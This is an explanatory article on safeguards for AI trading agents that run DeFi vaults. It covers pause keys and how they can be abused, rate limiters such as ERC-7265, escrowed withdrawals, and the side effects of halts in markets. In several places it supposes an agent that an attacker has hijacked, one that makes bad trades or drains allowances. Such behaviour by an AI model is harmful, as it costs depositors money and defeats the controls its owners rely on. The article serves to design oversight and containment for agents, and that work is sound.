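An automatic monitor needs a key on a connected computer, where a thief might steal it. Klas accepts this risk because his monitor's key can only trigger a pause, which people can reverse. People handle irreversible steps, such as taking back funds, and have more time to think once the theft has stopped.

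The contract itself has to restrict what the pauser's key can do. Optimism's *Deputy Pause Module* describes how a deputy key can pause the system on behalf of a more powerful account. It classes as critical any flaw that would let the deputy do more than pause, because the deputy could then act with the other account's powers. In the example vault, the separate "pauser" role appears only in the two pause functions, so a stolen pauser's key cannot trade, withdraw, restart the agent or change a limit.

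Lido already automates part of the process. Members of a committee that protects its deposits run a program that watches for a particular kind of malicious deposit. According to Lido, when the program finds one, it broadcasts a message that any single member can use to halt further deposits. One honest member can therefore stop the attack, even if most of the others are colluding with the attacker.

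### Abuse and loss of the pause key

A thief with a pause key could pause the vault just before a crash so that the agent cannot sell, or demand money to stop pausing it. A dishonest owner could use a pause to keep depositors from withdrawing. Losing the key can be just as bad if a pause has no expiry and only that key can lift it.

*Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (Ivanov, Guo and Yan, 2021) studies the powers that owners keep over token contracts, including the power to pause them. It estimates that almost 90% of the tokens in its sample gave someone special powers, though its own counts work out to 71%. By either figure, most of these tokens depended on someone keeping a key secure.

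A proposed "safe pause" lets any one of several trustees pause the contract, which reopens automatically after a deadline. Nobody can then pause it again for some time, so no trustee can keep it closed indefinitely.

The cooling period has to be long compared with the pause. If the example vault allowed five-day pauses with only one day between them, a thief with the key could keep it closed 83% of the time. With a 15-day cooling period, this falls to 25%.

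But a long cooling period can help attackers, who could provoke a false alarm, wait for the pause to end and then attack while nobody can pause the vault again. The pseudocode reduces this risk by letting the owner end the cooling period early and by never applying it to "pauseAgent". If a pauser's key has been stolen, the owner has to remove that pauser before ending the cooling period, or the thief can pause the vault again.

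Once a Lido committee pauses a contract, it can't pause that contract again until token holders vote to restore its power, according to Goverland's summary of the proposal. Each committee must also send a test transaction periodically or lose its authority, which can reveal a lost key before an emergency. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* similarly allows no second pause until an account called the Guardian resets the mechanism.

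The length of a pause should depend on how long a repair takes. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* set Lido's pause at twice the time its governance needs to react, plus one day. Lido's votes last five days, so the pause came to 11 days. The example vault's owner must wait two days before loosening a limit, so the same rule gives the five-day pause in the pseudocode. Optimism's standard pause lasts up to three months, which leaves more time for a difficult repair but would also make an abusive pause much more harmful.

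Some protocols let the power to pause expire as well. Users then need to trust the keyholders less, but the expiry can leave a protocol defenceless. When attackers exploited Balancer in November 2025, the time limit for pausing some of its older pools had passed, so nobody could stop the theft from them. Elem and Talmon recommend that the power expire only after the protocol has met security milestones, such as formal verification or a long bug-bounty programme with no critical findings.

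### Resuming

Before the owner restarts the agent, somebody has to find out why it stopped and whether the cause could affect other parts of the system. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. It changed that system but did not check more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders, and ten months later the router had no control that could do so.

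For the example vault, a careful restart could take six steps:

1. Save the logs, prompts and model outputs before anyone restarts a server, because a restart may erase them.
2. Establish whether the cause was a false alarm, a bad price, a stolen key, a hijacked model or a contract bug, and repair it.
3. Replace the agent's key, even if nobody appears to have stolen it. Somebody may still hold transactions signed with the old one that would become usable again when the pause ends.
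4. Run the agent in shadow mode, where it proposes trades but cannot sign them.
5. Reopen withdrawals.
6. Restart the agent with lower limits, such as five trades a day of at most 20,000 dollars each.

At those limits, the agent would lose at most about $9,100 a day, instead of $364,000, if ether were again overpriced by 10%. The owner must wait two days before raising the limits again, which guarantees a trial period.

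The pause may expire before the repair is finished, and the expiry time is public, so an attacker knows when to return. The agent remains off, but a bug in the withdrawal function would be open to attack again. The owner needs a way to extend the pause. Goverland's *LIP-28* describes how Lido handles this for some of its contracts. The same group of signers can start or extend a pause, but more of them must agree to extend it because the effects last longer and the decision is less urgent.

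Resuming should usually require more agreement than pausing, since restarting too early can lose far more money than waiting another hour. Linea's *PauseManager* has separate roles for pausing and resuming. In the example vault, any one pauser could stop the agent, while the owner's account could require two of three people to restart it, at least one of whom does not work for the operator. The agent and the monitor should have no vote, because the agent may still be under an attacker's control and the monitor can confirm only that its own signals look normal again.

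Moving users' money to repair the damage requires even broader approval. After the theft from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, validators on the Sui blockchain froze $162 million in the attacker's accounts by refusing to process their transactions. The money was recovered only after a vote, requested by Cetus, in which holders of 90.9% of the stake approved the necessary software upgrade.

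## Limits on how fast money can leave

A rate limiter is a contract rule that caps how much value can leave in a given time. Unlike a pause, it works without a person or a monitor first recognising an attack, because it applies the same cap to a thief, a hijacked agent and an honest depositor. It takes effect inside the transaction that moves the money, so it can limit a theft that would be over before any pause took effect. However, it only limits the loss, and it sometimes delays honest users.

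### Counting what has left

The simplest limiter uses a fixed window. Suppose the example vault lets up to 500,000 dollars leave each hour and resets its counter on the hour. A thief can take 500,000 dollars just before 11:00 and another 500,000 just after, withdrawing twice the cap within a minute without breaking the rule.

A rolling window closes this gap by counting everything that left in the previous 60 minutes. But the contract must then record recent withdrawals, and storage on a blockchain is expensive. One withdrawal of $500,000 also stops everyone else from withdrawing for an hour.

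A refilling allowance, which programmers call a token bucket, needs only two stored numbers that change: the amount available and the time of the last withdrawal. The allowance refills at a steady rate, r, up to a maximum, B:

```
available = min(B, available + r × time since last withdrawal)
require amount <= available
available = available − amount
```

At the start of an attack, at most B is available. Over the next period of length T, the allowance gains at most rT, and it can never fall below zero. The most that can leave is therefore B + rT. If the example vault sets B at 500,000 dollars and r at 500,000 dollars an hour, and a monitor pauses it after six minutes, the loss is at most

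500,000 + 500,000 × 0.1 = 550,000 dollars, or 5.5% of the vault.

| Method | Most that can leave in 6 minutes | Most that can leave in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 500,000 dollars an hour | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |
| Rolling window, 500,000 dollars an hour | 500,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| Refilling allowance, with B and r as above | 550,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |

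Over a full hour, the refilling allowance lets out as much money as the fixed window, so its advantage depends on a fast pause. In that case, B matters much more than the refill rate r. Halving B would save 250,000 dollars, whereas cutting the response time from six minutes to one would save only about 42,000. Even a committee that took 25 minutes to respond would limit the loss to about 708,000 dollars. The refill rate matters when nobody notices the theft, because it determines how long the vault takes to empty, which here is 19 hours.

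Refilling allowances are already in production. Chainlink's *Rate Limit Management Overview* describes them for CCIP, the company's service for moving tokens between blockchains. Each token pool has separate limits on incoming and outgoing transfers for every chain it connects to. Because these limits are independent, a thief who could exploit ten connections with identical limits could take 10 × (B + rT).

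Chainlink warns operators that a wrong setting can halt transfers or let through more than they intended, and it tells them to check the units. The stablecoin USDC has 6 decimal places and many other tokens have 18, so an operator who confused the two could set a limit a trillion times too high.

### The ERC-7265 proposal

In July 2023, a group of developers proposed ERC-7265, a standard rate-limiter interface that any DeFi protocol on Ethereum could use. The protocol sends its outgoing tokens through a separate breaker contract, which tracks how much of each token has entered and left over a recent period. The breaker trips if the net outflow exceeds a set share of the protocol's holdings of that token. The protocol's developers choose in advance whether the breaker reverts a withdrawal over the limit or holds the tokens for a cooling period.

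According to Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* (2023), two of the developers, Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet, studied ordinary use of DeFi protocols and found that a protocol rarely loses more than 25% of its holdings suddenly unless somebody is hacking it. This suggests that a 25% limit would seldom trip by accident. But it would also let a thief take $2.5 million from the example vault, more than four times the loss with the tighter allowance.

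The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* (2023) quotes Bank's claim that with the breaker "the majority of funds can be recovered". A 25% limit could achieve this if everything else worked. The proposal was for protocols whose governance can upgrade their contracts, since a protocol with fixed code could not add a breaker later.

In August 2023, contributors proposed a more flexible version that could track other quantities, such as a price, and use interchangeable modules to set the response to a breach. It would also restrict each quantity separately, so a breach in one token would not have to restrict the others.

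ERC-7265 has not become a standard. In December 2025, Ethereum's official list did not include it among the final standards, the proposals under review or the drafts, so it is at best "stagnant", the label for proposals that people have stopped developing.

Adoption also appears limited. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, an essay from the investment firm Ethereal Ventures, was written by a security reviewer who knew of no live version at the time. *[SNIP] Circuit Breakers* proposes a version for another blockchain, Starknet, but describes the code as unfinished.

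The design has still influenced individual projects. Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress* describes a breaker with a refilling allowance and an "elastic buffer", which allows more withdrawals after recent deposits. Yeet, a DeFi game on the Berachain blockchain, included an ERC-7265 breaker in the code it gave auditors in 2024.

### Deciding what to count

A limiter can count gross outflow, meaning everything that leaves, or net outflow, which subtracts what comes in. Net counting causes fewer false alarms, because heavy withdrawals don't use up the allowance when deposits match them. But it also lets a thief take more when deposits are high. If depositors add 3 million dollars in an hour, a thief can take 3.5 million under a net cap of 500,000 dollars.

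Klas warns that thieves can make such deposits themselves. They gain nothing if they have to leave the money behind, but they do gain if they can withdraw it by a route that the limiter does not count. Klas therefore recommends a separate cap on gross outflow, which deposits cannot raise.

Net counting also depends on correct prices. In the earlier example, an agent pays 200,000 dollars for ether worth about 182,000 because the oracle's price is 10% too high. A net limiter using the same oracle would record 200,000 dollars in each direction, for a net outflow of zero. A gross limiter would record the 200,000 dollars paid out.

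Developers disagree about whether the cap should be a fixed amount or a percentage of deposits. QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* prefers a percentage, because a fixed amount becomes outdated as a protocol grows and somebody may update it incorrectly. Klas prefers a fixed amount that the team reviews periodically, because an attacker who can inflate the protocol's apparent value also raises a percentage cap. If a manipulated price made the example vault look ten times as large, a 5% cap would rise from $500,000 to $5 million, half of what the vault actually held.

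For the example vault, a reasonable compromise would be a cap of 5% of the vault's lowest value in the past day, up to a fixed maximum. A sudden jump in value would then not raise the cap, and the cap would shrink automatically if depositors left.

Deciding which payments to count is harder. Klas advises limiting the protocol's losses but not users' withdrawals of their own money, which would trip the limiter on busy days. This distinction is hard to apply to a vault. In Klas's example of an attack, a bug lets a thief create unbacked shares and redeem them for real assets. The contract processes these redemptions like ordinary withdrawals, so a limiter that excluded withdrawals would also exclude the theft.

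The example vault therefore has to count withdrawals and make the resulting delays tolerable. In lending protocols, a limiter can also create bad debt by blocking liquidations.

### Withdrawals over the limit

The easiest response to a withdrawal that exceeds the limit is to revert it. In Upside's design, users try again once the allowance has refilled. Klas objects that an attacker can keep trying too, while honest users remain exposed to the risks they wanted to escape. If many users rushed to withdraw at once, the refilled allowance would probably go to whoever had the fastest software.

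Klas instead proposes closing the user's position in full and delaying only the cash. The contract holds the part over the cap in escrow and gives the user a claim to it, which it pays as the allowance recovers. If a depositor withdraws 2 million dollars from the example vault when the allowance is full, 500,000 dollars arrives immediately and the other 1.5 million over the next three hours. A false alarm then delays a payment instead of making the withdrawal fail, so the owner can accept a tighter cap.

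Escrow also leaves more money to recover after a real attack. In Klas's example, the thief's first redemptions get through, but later ones go into escrow. Within a few updates of the chain, the monitor detects that the shares no longer match the assets and pauses the affected vault. The team can then cancel the thief's claims, so the loss is roughly what the limiter allowed out before the pause.

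This protects depositors properly only if the contract sets the money aside. If the example vault held only ether, it would need to sell $1.5 million worth to cover the claim above, which would take eight of the agent's 20 daily trades at $200,000 each. Until the agent finished those trades, either the departing depositor or the remaining ones would bear the risk of a fall in ether's price.

Somebody also has to review queued withdrawals before the money leaves. StableUnit's *Circuit Breaker* describes a breaker that releases queued withdrawals after 24 hours unless an administrator or a vote intervenes. The deadline keeps the breaker from freezing users' money indefinitely, but a thief gets the money if nobody reacts within a day.

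Other contracts may not be able to handle a claim instead of cash. DeFi transactions often chain several protocols on the assumption that each one pays immediately. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum* points out that a single delayed payment breaks the whole chain. It also argues that investors will value a token less if they can't always cash it in immediately. Klas accepts that developers of other protocols would have to learn how to handle claims.

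Agents need the same preparation. If one of the example agent's lending venues paid out partly in claims, the tool layer would have to report those claims to the model. Otherwise the model might treat the missing cash as a loss, or keep requesting a withdrawal that the venue had already accepted.

### A separate allowance for the agent

An allowance that suits depositors is too small for the agent. Three full-size trades total 600,000 dollars, more than the depositor allowance, and the agent may make 20 a day. If the agent and depositors shared an allowance, ordinary rebalancing could use it up and leave depositors unable to withdraw. A hijacked agent could use it up deliberately by moving money back and forth between two lending protocols.

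Raising the shared allowance would solve that problem but weaken the protection. If B were 4 million dollars, enough for a full day of trades, a thief with forged shares could take 4.05 million in six minutes instead of 550,000.

Klas argues that the boundary between a protocol and its users is the one that ultimately needs protection, and that money can move under higher limits between protocols that trust each other. The example vault could apply this by counting payments to depositors separately from the agent's trades on approved venues. The rule about recipients makes this separation safe because it prevents the agent from using its trading allowance to pay a stranger.

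Suppose the agent's allowance is capped at 600,000 dollars and refills by 200,000 an hour. If ether were overpriced by 10%, a hijacked agent could spend about 683,000 dollars in the 25 minutes a committee might take to respond. It would lose about 62,000 dollars, compared with 364,000 if it could make all 20 trades at once. After using up its allowance, the agent can make only one full-size trade an hour, but an agent that has not traded recently can still make three in quick succession if it needs to.

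This protection would slow the agent in a crisis. Moving its full daily limit of 4 million dollars would take 17 hours, far too long if a lending protocol is failing. The contract should therefore exempt transfers from a lending venue back to the vault. These transfers keep the money under the vault's control, and a hijacked agent that made them unnecessarily would mostly cost depositors some interest.

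### What auditors found in Yeet's breaker

The audit firm Zellic reviewed Yeet's code from 8 to 12 October 2024 for its developer, Sanguine Labs. The resulting report, *Yeet* (Kamensec and Lee, 2024), lists eight findings, three of them critical. At least two of the eight concern the circuit breaker. One of these, *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, calls the contract "both erroneous and complicated" and recommends considering whether Yeet needed it.

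One objection was that the breaker measured the number of tokens rather than their value. A limit of 200 ether is worth 500,000 dollars when ether costs 2,500 dollars, but 1 million dollars if the price doubles and 250,000 dollars if it halves. An administrator can adjust the limit, but perhaps not fast enough in a volatile market. Measuring value would require an oracle, and a wrong price could make the limit too loose or too tight. For a vault that holds mostly stablecoins, a limit in tokens may be safer.

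Zellic also warned that anyone with enough money could trip the breaker on purpose and lock other users' funds until an administrator lifted the restriction. Everyone, including the person who had tripped the breaker, could then claim their locked funds at once. Users who had requested withdrawals earlier would get no priority, and the rush of withdrawals could move the token's price. Administrators also had no way to recover stolen assets once the breaker had recorded them as locked, which removed much of the benefit of holding them.

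*(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum* notes that the proposal's documentation acknowledges a version of this attack. An attacker makes a large deposit, waits until it no longer raises the withdrawal limit, and then withdraws it, using up everybody's allowance. Letting deposits raise the limit for longer makes this harder, but it also gives thieves more time to exploit the higher limit. The essay suggests discouraging large deposits through the protocol's website, although an attacker could call the contract directly.

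In the example vault, an attacker with 500,000 dollars could repeatedly withdraw and redeposit the money, using up the allowance each time it refilled. If the vault paid claims in the order it received them, each new request would go to the back of the queue, so the attacker could delay any other depositor by only about an hour. An attacker with more money could cause a longer delay.

The second finding was a coding mistake. Zellic's *Circuit Breaker's unsafe casting results in errors during liquidity tracking* describes how an extremely large withdrawal could change sign when the contract converted it to another number format. The breaker would then count it as a deposit and loosen the limit. Zellic rated the problem low severity because the withdrawal would have to exceed about 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ of a token's smallest units, far more than any ordinary token has.

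Sanguine Labs acknowledged and fixed the conversion error. Zellic published no response from the company to the broader criticism of the breaker's design. The error was practically harmless, but it supports Zellic's argument that extra safety code gives auditors more to check and creates more opportunities for developers to make mistakes.

### Slow thefts and small vaults

A thief can read a limiter's settings as easily as its owner can. Sigma Prime's *Defensive Protocol Design* warns that an attacker may split a theft into transactions that each stay just under a public limit. Splitting defeats a limit on single transactions, but a rate limiter adds the transactions together, so the thief has to withdraw more slowly to get around it.

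A thief can get around the limit by withdrawing slowly if nobody is watching. At 50,000 dollars an hour, a tenth of the refill rate, a thief would empty the example vault in a little over eight days without approaching the limit. The owner could add a second allowance with a maximum of 1 million dollars that refills by 1 million a day. A thief who went unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend could then take at most 3.5 million dollars instead of the whole vault. But if all the depositors wanted to leave, the last would wait nine days for their money.

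Klas acknowledges that a theft slow enough to resemble ordinary activity will stay under the caps. Such a theft fails only if it breaks an invariant that the monitor checks, as forged shares do no matter how slowly the thief redeems them.

Bad trades by a hijacked agent break no invariant, and a limiter that counts outflows cannot distinguish them from ordinary rebalancing. Stopping them requires the separate cap on total losses described earlier.

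Small vaults have the opposite problem. Klas notes that a small protocol's legitimate withdrawals on a busy day may exceed even a generous percentage cap, so some false alarms are unavoidable. If deposits are equal, one depositor leaving a vault of fewer than 20 is enough to exceed a 5% cap, and two leaving a vault of seven are enough to exceed a 25% cap.

ERC-7265 lets developers set a minimum amount below which the limit does not apply. This minimum prevents many false alarms but leaves the smallest protocols with little or no protection. Escrow seems better for a small shared vault, where waiting a few hours for cash is usually a minor inconvenience.

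A smart account with a single owner, such as those that Giza's agents manage, needs a different rule. The owner may reasonably withdraw everything at once, since the account has no other depositors to protect. The limiter should apply to the agent's key but not the owner's.

### Calls to make rate limiters compulsory

Klas wrote in July 2026 that circuit breakers were "being mandated across the board" but did not say who was mandating them. The public evidence suggests pressure and encouragement rather than rules.

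Much of the pressure for rate limits followed a theft from the DeFi protocol KelpDAO on 19 April 2026, when an attacker used a forged message to take 116,500 rsETH, a token backed by staked ether, from a bridge. BeInCrypto's *BitGo, Polygon Among Industry Giants Pushing Rate Limits* (2026) puts the loss at $292 million and reports that industry figures responded by calling for mandatory caps on transfers and on how quickly the supply of a token used as collateral can grow. A rate limit on the bridge could have reduced the loss even if the forgery went undetected. But the people calling for these limits had no general power to impose them.

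The Stellar Development Foundation, which supports the Stellar blockchain, has gone further than most in writing down what it expects. In *Stellar DeFi Security Standards and Best Practices*, Rice calls on protocols to build and test circuit breakers and emergency pauses and to watch for unusual withdrawals, but he does not specifically ask for rate limiters. He also rejects "heavy-handed gatekeeping" and does not expect every protocol to meet the standards from the start.

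The Sui Foundation supports the blockchain on which Klas built Kai's monitor. Through its *Ecosystem Security Expansion Initiative*, it offers developers security tools and contract templates with safe default settings. These could spread good practice without forcing anyone to adopt it.

No chain or foundation appears to require rate limiters yet. Before depositing in an agent's vault, people therefore need to check whether its contract has one, what its current limits are and who can raise them.

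## What a halt does to open positions and to the market

A pause or a tight rate limit stops an agent from making new mistakes, but its existing positions still gain and lose value. This hardly matters for a vault that holds only stablecoins, but a badly timed halt can be expensive for one that has borrowed.

Suppose the example vault has deposited 4 million dollars' worth of ether at one of its lending venues and borrowed 2.8 million dollars in stablecoins against it. The debt is 70% of the collateral's value, and the venue allows liquidation at 80%. Liquidation therefore becomes possible when the collateral is worth

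2,800,000 / 0.8 = 3,500,000 dollars,

which is a fall of 12.5%. If a breaker halts the agent after ether has fallen 10%, the collateral is worth 3.6 million dollars, and a further fall of about 2.8% exposes the loan to liquidation. If ether's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3.4%, as in the earlier calculations, a simple random-walk model puts the chance of this at about 40% within a day and 70% within a five-day pause. Just after a crash the chance is probably higher, because volatile days tend to come together.

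A working agent could bring the debt back to 70% by repaying $280,000 in two transactions, but a halted agent cannot repay anything. If liquidators repaid the whole loan and took collateral worth 5% more than they paid, the vault would lose $140,000 on top of its losses from the fall in ether's price.

Repaying is much harder without spare stablecoins. The agent would have to withdraw some ether, sell it, repay part of the loan and repeat, because withdrawing too much at once would push the debt past 80%. The first round could free only 100,000 dollars. Getting back to 70% would take six rounds, ignoring fees and price changes, or 18 of the day's 20 transactions if each withdrawal, sale and repayment counts as one.

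### Letting the vault reduce its risk

A halt should therefore block actions that add risk and allow those that reduce it. For lending protocols, Klas similarly recommends either exempting liquidations, repayments and other debt reductions from a rate limiter, provided the contract's own checks cover them, or setting their limits high enough for a crisis.

| Action | During a halt | Main drawback of allowing it |
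|---|---|---|
| Borrowing more or buying ether | Block | It increases the possible loss |
| Repaying a loan | Allow | The money may be lost if the venue is failing |
| Adding collateral | Allow up to a cap | It puts more of the vault's money in one venue |
| Selling ether to repay a loan | Allow if two independent oracles agree | A wrong price could lead to a cheap sale |

Repayment is usually better than adding collateral because it takes less money. Restoring the example loan to 70% requires repaying 280,000 dollars or adding 400,000 dollars of collateral.

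The model should not control these exceptions, since a hijacked model may be the reason for the halt. The owner can instead give a short fixed program its own key, which can call only this function:

```
function reduceDebt(amount):
    require caller is the owner or the repayment program
    require debt / collateral > 0.75
    require amount <= 200,000
    require amount <= debt − 0.7 × collateral
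    repay the loan from the vault's stablecoins
```

The program would first act when ether had fallen about 6.7%, repaying roughly $187,000. A reserve of $1.4 million would hold the debt at 70% even if ether lost half its value. Auditors could review the whole program, and a person could do its job more slowly.

The lending protocol Aave applied a similar rule in April 2026, after the theft of rsETH from KelpDAO's bridge. It blocked new deposits and new borrowing of rsETH but still allowed repayments and liquidations, according to its *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026).

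However, permission to act is of little use if the money can't be withdrawn. Borrowers had taken nearly all the ether deposited in Aave's main markets on five blockchains, leaving less than $20 worth on each. DeFi Saver, which makes software for managing loans, warned in *The Kelp DAO hack affected your position?* that owners who could not withdraw their ether would be unable to defend their positions in a crash. The example vault should therefore keep its repayment reserve in its own contract rather than on deposit at a lending venue.

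### When the safe action does harm

A sensible precaution can cause a loss if the oracle's price is wrong. Suppose the oracle prices ether 10% too low, and the lending venue uses the same oracle. The vault is then in real danger of liquidation, so repaying the loan makes sense, but selling ether does not, because the slippage rule would compare the sale with the false price. The vault could sell about $222,000 worth of ether for as little as $199,000.

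Repayment can also be a mistake if the venue is failing. If the vault never recovered its 3.6 million dollars of collateral from the venue but kept the 2.8 million dollars it had borrowed, it would lose 800,000 dollars. Repaying 280,000 dollars first would raise that loss to 1.08 million dollars.

On a lending protocol, a deposit of collateral may be part of an attack. Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker deposited 53.2 million units of a thinly traded token called THE, 3.67 times the deposit cap, and borrowed about $14.9 million against the inflated position. Venus, a lending protocol on BNB Chain, was left with just over $2 million of bad debt. If a halt blocked borrowing but let anyone add collateral, an attacker with an existing loan could still use overvalued tokens to avoid liquidation.

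Even liquidations, which normally protect a lender, harm borrowers when the price is wrong. Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* reports that a misconfigured price cap made Aave undervalue wstETH, a token backed by staked ether. Liquidators seized about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts and profited by nearly 499 ether. A halt on liquidations would have protected those borrowers.

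A breaker did prevent such liquidations a year before the KelpDAO theft. A faulty upgrade had created too much rsETH, which would have lowered its exchange rate. Aave's *rsETH precautionary freezing 30/04/2025* (2025) explains that rsETH's own breaker rejected the unexpected drop and paused deposits and withdrawals, so borrowers on Aave were not liquidated. During the October 2025 crash, Aave avoided needless liquidations by fixing USDe's price to another stablecoin, USDT. Dune notes doubts about whether overriding the market is wise in the long run. Like Binance's minimum price for USDe, either of these measures could have hidden a real loss.

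A lending protocol should therefore delay liquidations only briefly, and only when its price sources disagree. The example vault can allow repayments more freely, because a false price does not change how much the vault owes.

### How one halt causes losses elsewhere

Lending protocols depend on liquidators who can move and sell collateral. When the example loan reaches its liquidation point, its collateral is worth $3.5 million. Liquidators who expect collateral worth 5% more than they pay need $2.94 million of it to clear the debt, so bad debt becomes likely if the collateral loses another 16% of its value before they can act.

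A halt on a token's transfers uses up this margin. During the five-minute halt that Vander Vos proposes, nobody could repay a loan in the halted token or send that token to a liquidator as collateral. Five minutes would probably not harm a loan with a 16% margin, but Aave reported that most of the affected rsETH loans had started at up to 95% of the collateral's value, which leaves almost no margin. Klas describes the same problem when an exchange limits withdrawals on its own, which can block sales that a lending protocol's liquidators need to make.

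During the collapse of the token LUNA, Chainlink's price feed for it reached a built-in floor and stopped at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May 2022. Chainlink said this circuit breaker had triggered automatically, according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. Venus continued to accept LUNA at the last reported price while the market price fell to about one cent. Someone could therefore buy $10,000 of LUNA and deposit it as collateral that Venus valued at about $107,000.

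Venus Protocol noticed the gap about four hours later and paused at about 15:15 UTC. It initially put the shortfall left by borrowers at about $14.2 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* reports that another lending protocol, Blizz Finance, lost everything it held, about $8.3 million, after the same feed stopped. The breaker was only part of the cause, because both protocols kept lending against a price that had stopped updating. Venus promised to add alerts and a backup feed, and to pause any market without a working feed. An agent's vault could similarly block borrowing and purchases as soon as a price is out of date, while still allowing repayment.

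A halt can also stop price updates and liquidations together. During the October 2025 crash, an accounting error triggered a failsafe on dYdX, a leveraged trading exchange that runs on its own blockchain, and the entire chain stopped for about eight hours. According to dYdX's *October 2025* (2025), the failsafe was meant to prevent the creation of unbacked funds, but there was no shortfall. When the chain restarted, some validators had not restarted the program that supplies prices, so the exchange briefly used old prices. An owner restarting a vault should check that its prices are current before allowing any trade that relies on them.

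### The rush before a halt

A halt can affect prices before it begins. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares gradually over an hour, but the market is close to a level that would stop trading. Selling everything now avoids the risk of being unable to sell the rest later. If many investors do this, they push the price toward the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, traces the theory to a 1994 model by Subrahmanyam.

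China introduced market-wide breakers on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in its CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. Jian and colleagues give these times for the two days on which the index reached both levels:

| Date | 5% fall | Trading resumes | 7% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 13:12 | 13:27 | 13:33 |
| 7 January | 09:42 | 09:57 | 09:58 |

The regulator suspended the breakers from 8 January, after four trading days. It said they had amplified volatility, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The thresholds were also very tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that they would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer.

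Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second data on index futures. As the index approached a breaker, the chance of a sudden price jump rose, but ordinary volatility and the chance of a further small fall did not. Demand for immediate trades also increased, with no matching increase in orders available to meet it. They found no similar pattern during a large price move in a period without breakers, which supports the idea that the breakers contributed to the jumps.

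But two days of halts are a small sample, and the breakers were not the only possible cause of the fall. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news during the trial, whereas BOFIT attributes part of the selling to the end of a six-month ban on share sales by large investors. The breakers may well have made the fall worse, but the evidence does not establish how much of it they caused.

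Later work supports the general theory. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply when a breaker is close to triggering, and reported that market data fit it. In the theoretical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is weaker when volatility, rather than a fixed price level, triggers the halt.

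There is also good evidence that halts can calm a market. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada studied pauses in single shares in Tokyo, where the thresholds are fixed amounts in yen and so represent different percentage moves for different shares. This let them separate the effect of a pause from that of the price move that caused it. They found that pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. But Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that pauses on Nasdaq helped investors find a price during the break but caused extra volatility afterward.

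The four US market-wide halts in March 2020 also produced mixed results. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reported that prices seemed to fall faster near the 7% threshold, but cited the New York Stock Exchange's finding that the market then steadied near that level on three of the four days. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts, which is inconsistent with a panic. Prices could still have fallen faster near the threshold if buyers withdrew, even without a rush of sellers.

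The evidence in favour of halts applies less well to a DeFi vault. In Tokyo, pauses worked partly because traders used the time to place orders on the other side of the market. A paused vault collects no such orders, and its tokens keep trading elsewhere.

The magnet effect could still occur as a run by depositors. Suppose the example vault owes depositors 10 million dollars but has only 9 million after a loss that its share price does not yet reflect. If everyone stays, each depositor loses 10%. If depositors with 4 million dollars withdraw in full before a pause, the rest have 5 million dollars to cover claims of 6 million and lose about 17%. Anyone who expects a pause soon therefore has a reason to withdraw first. Pausing only the agent, or paying large withdrawals in stages, weakens that reason, but paying early leavers in full is still unfair to the rest.

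Automated users would have an advantage in such a run. After the KelpDAO theft, a commenter on Aave's forum pointed out that people with bots could withdraw as soon as a borrower repaid some ether, while ordinary depositors could not react in time.

### Many agents stopping or selling at once

Settings that are safe for one vault may fail when many vaults share them. Suppose 50 copies of the example vault all reach the same trigger after a 10% fall, and each tries to sell 200,000 dollars' worth of ether in the same block. They all trade in one pool with 200 million dollars on each side. The first three sales succeed. The fourth would get about 0.7% less than the reference price, so the vault's slippage rule would revert the sale, and that vault and the remaining 46 would have to wait for the pool's price to recover.

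Without the slippage rule, all 50 sales would go through and push the pool's price down by another 9.3%. Ether would then be about 18% below its starting price in that pool. A lending venue that took its price from the pool would start liquidating the vaults' loans, which become eligible once ether has fallen 12.5%.

If the vaults halted instead of selling, nobody would be managing their loans. Another 2.8% fall would expose all 50 loans, with $140 million of debt, to liquidation at the same price. Repaying from a stablecoin reserve avoids both problems because it does not require selling ether.

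A market may be unable to absorb trades even when many programs are ready to make them. In the attack on Venus's THE market, BlockSec counted 254 liquidation bots competing across 8,048 transactions, yet $2.15 million of bad debt remained. Those were specialised bots, so the case does not show how language-model agents would behave. Agents that share a model may also make the same mistake at the same time, but how often this happens in real trading is still an open question. DX Terminal Pro would be a good setting in which to study it, because its vaults all used one model.

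Owners could spread out their triggers, a plausible but untested precaution. If the owners of the 50 vaults chose triggers at random between falls of 8% and 12%, about 12 or 13 vaults would halt for each percentage point in that range, giving other traders more time to respond. But some vaults would halt earlier than their owners wanted, and others later.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes graded halts for entire markets of AI agents. Monitors would look for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an abnormal share of resources. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit requests for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Overseers would also have to track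 tasks that a stopped agent had delegated to others, since those might still be running.

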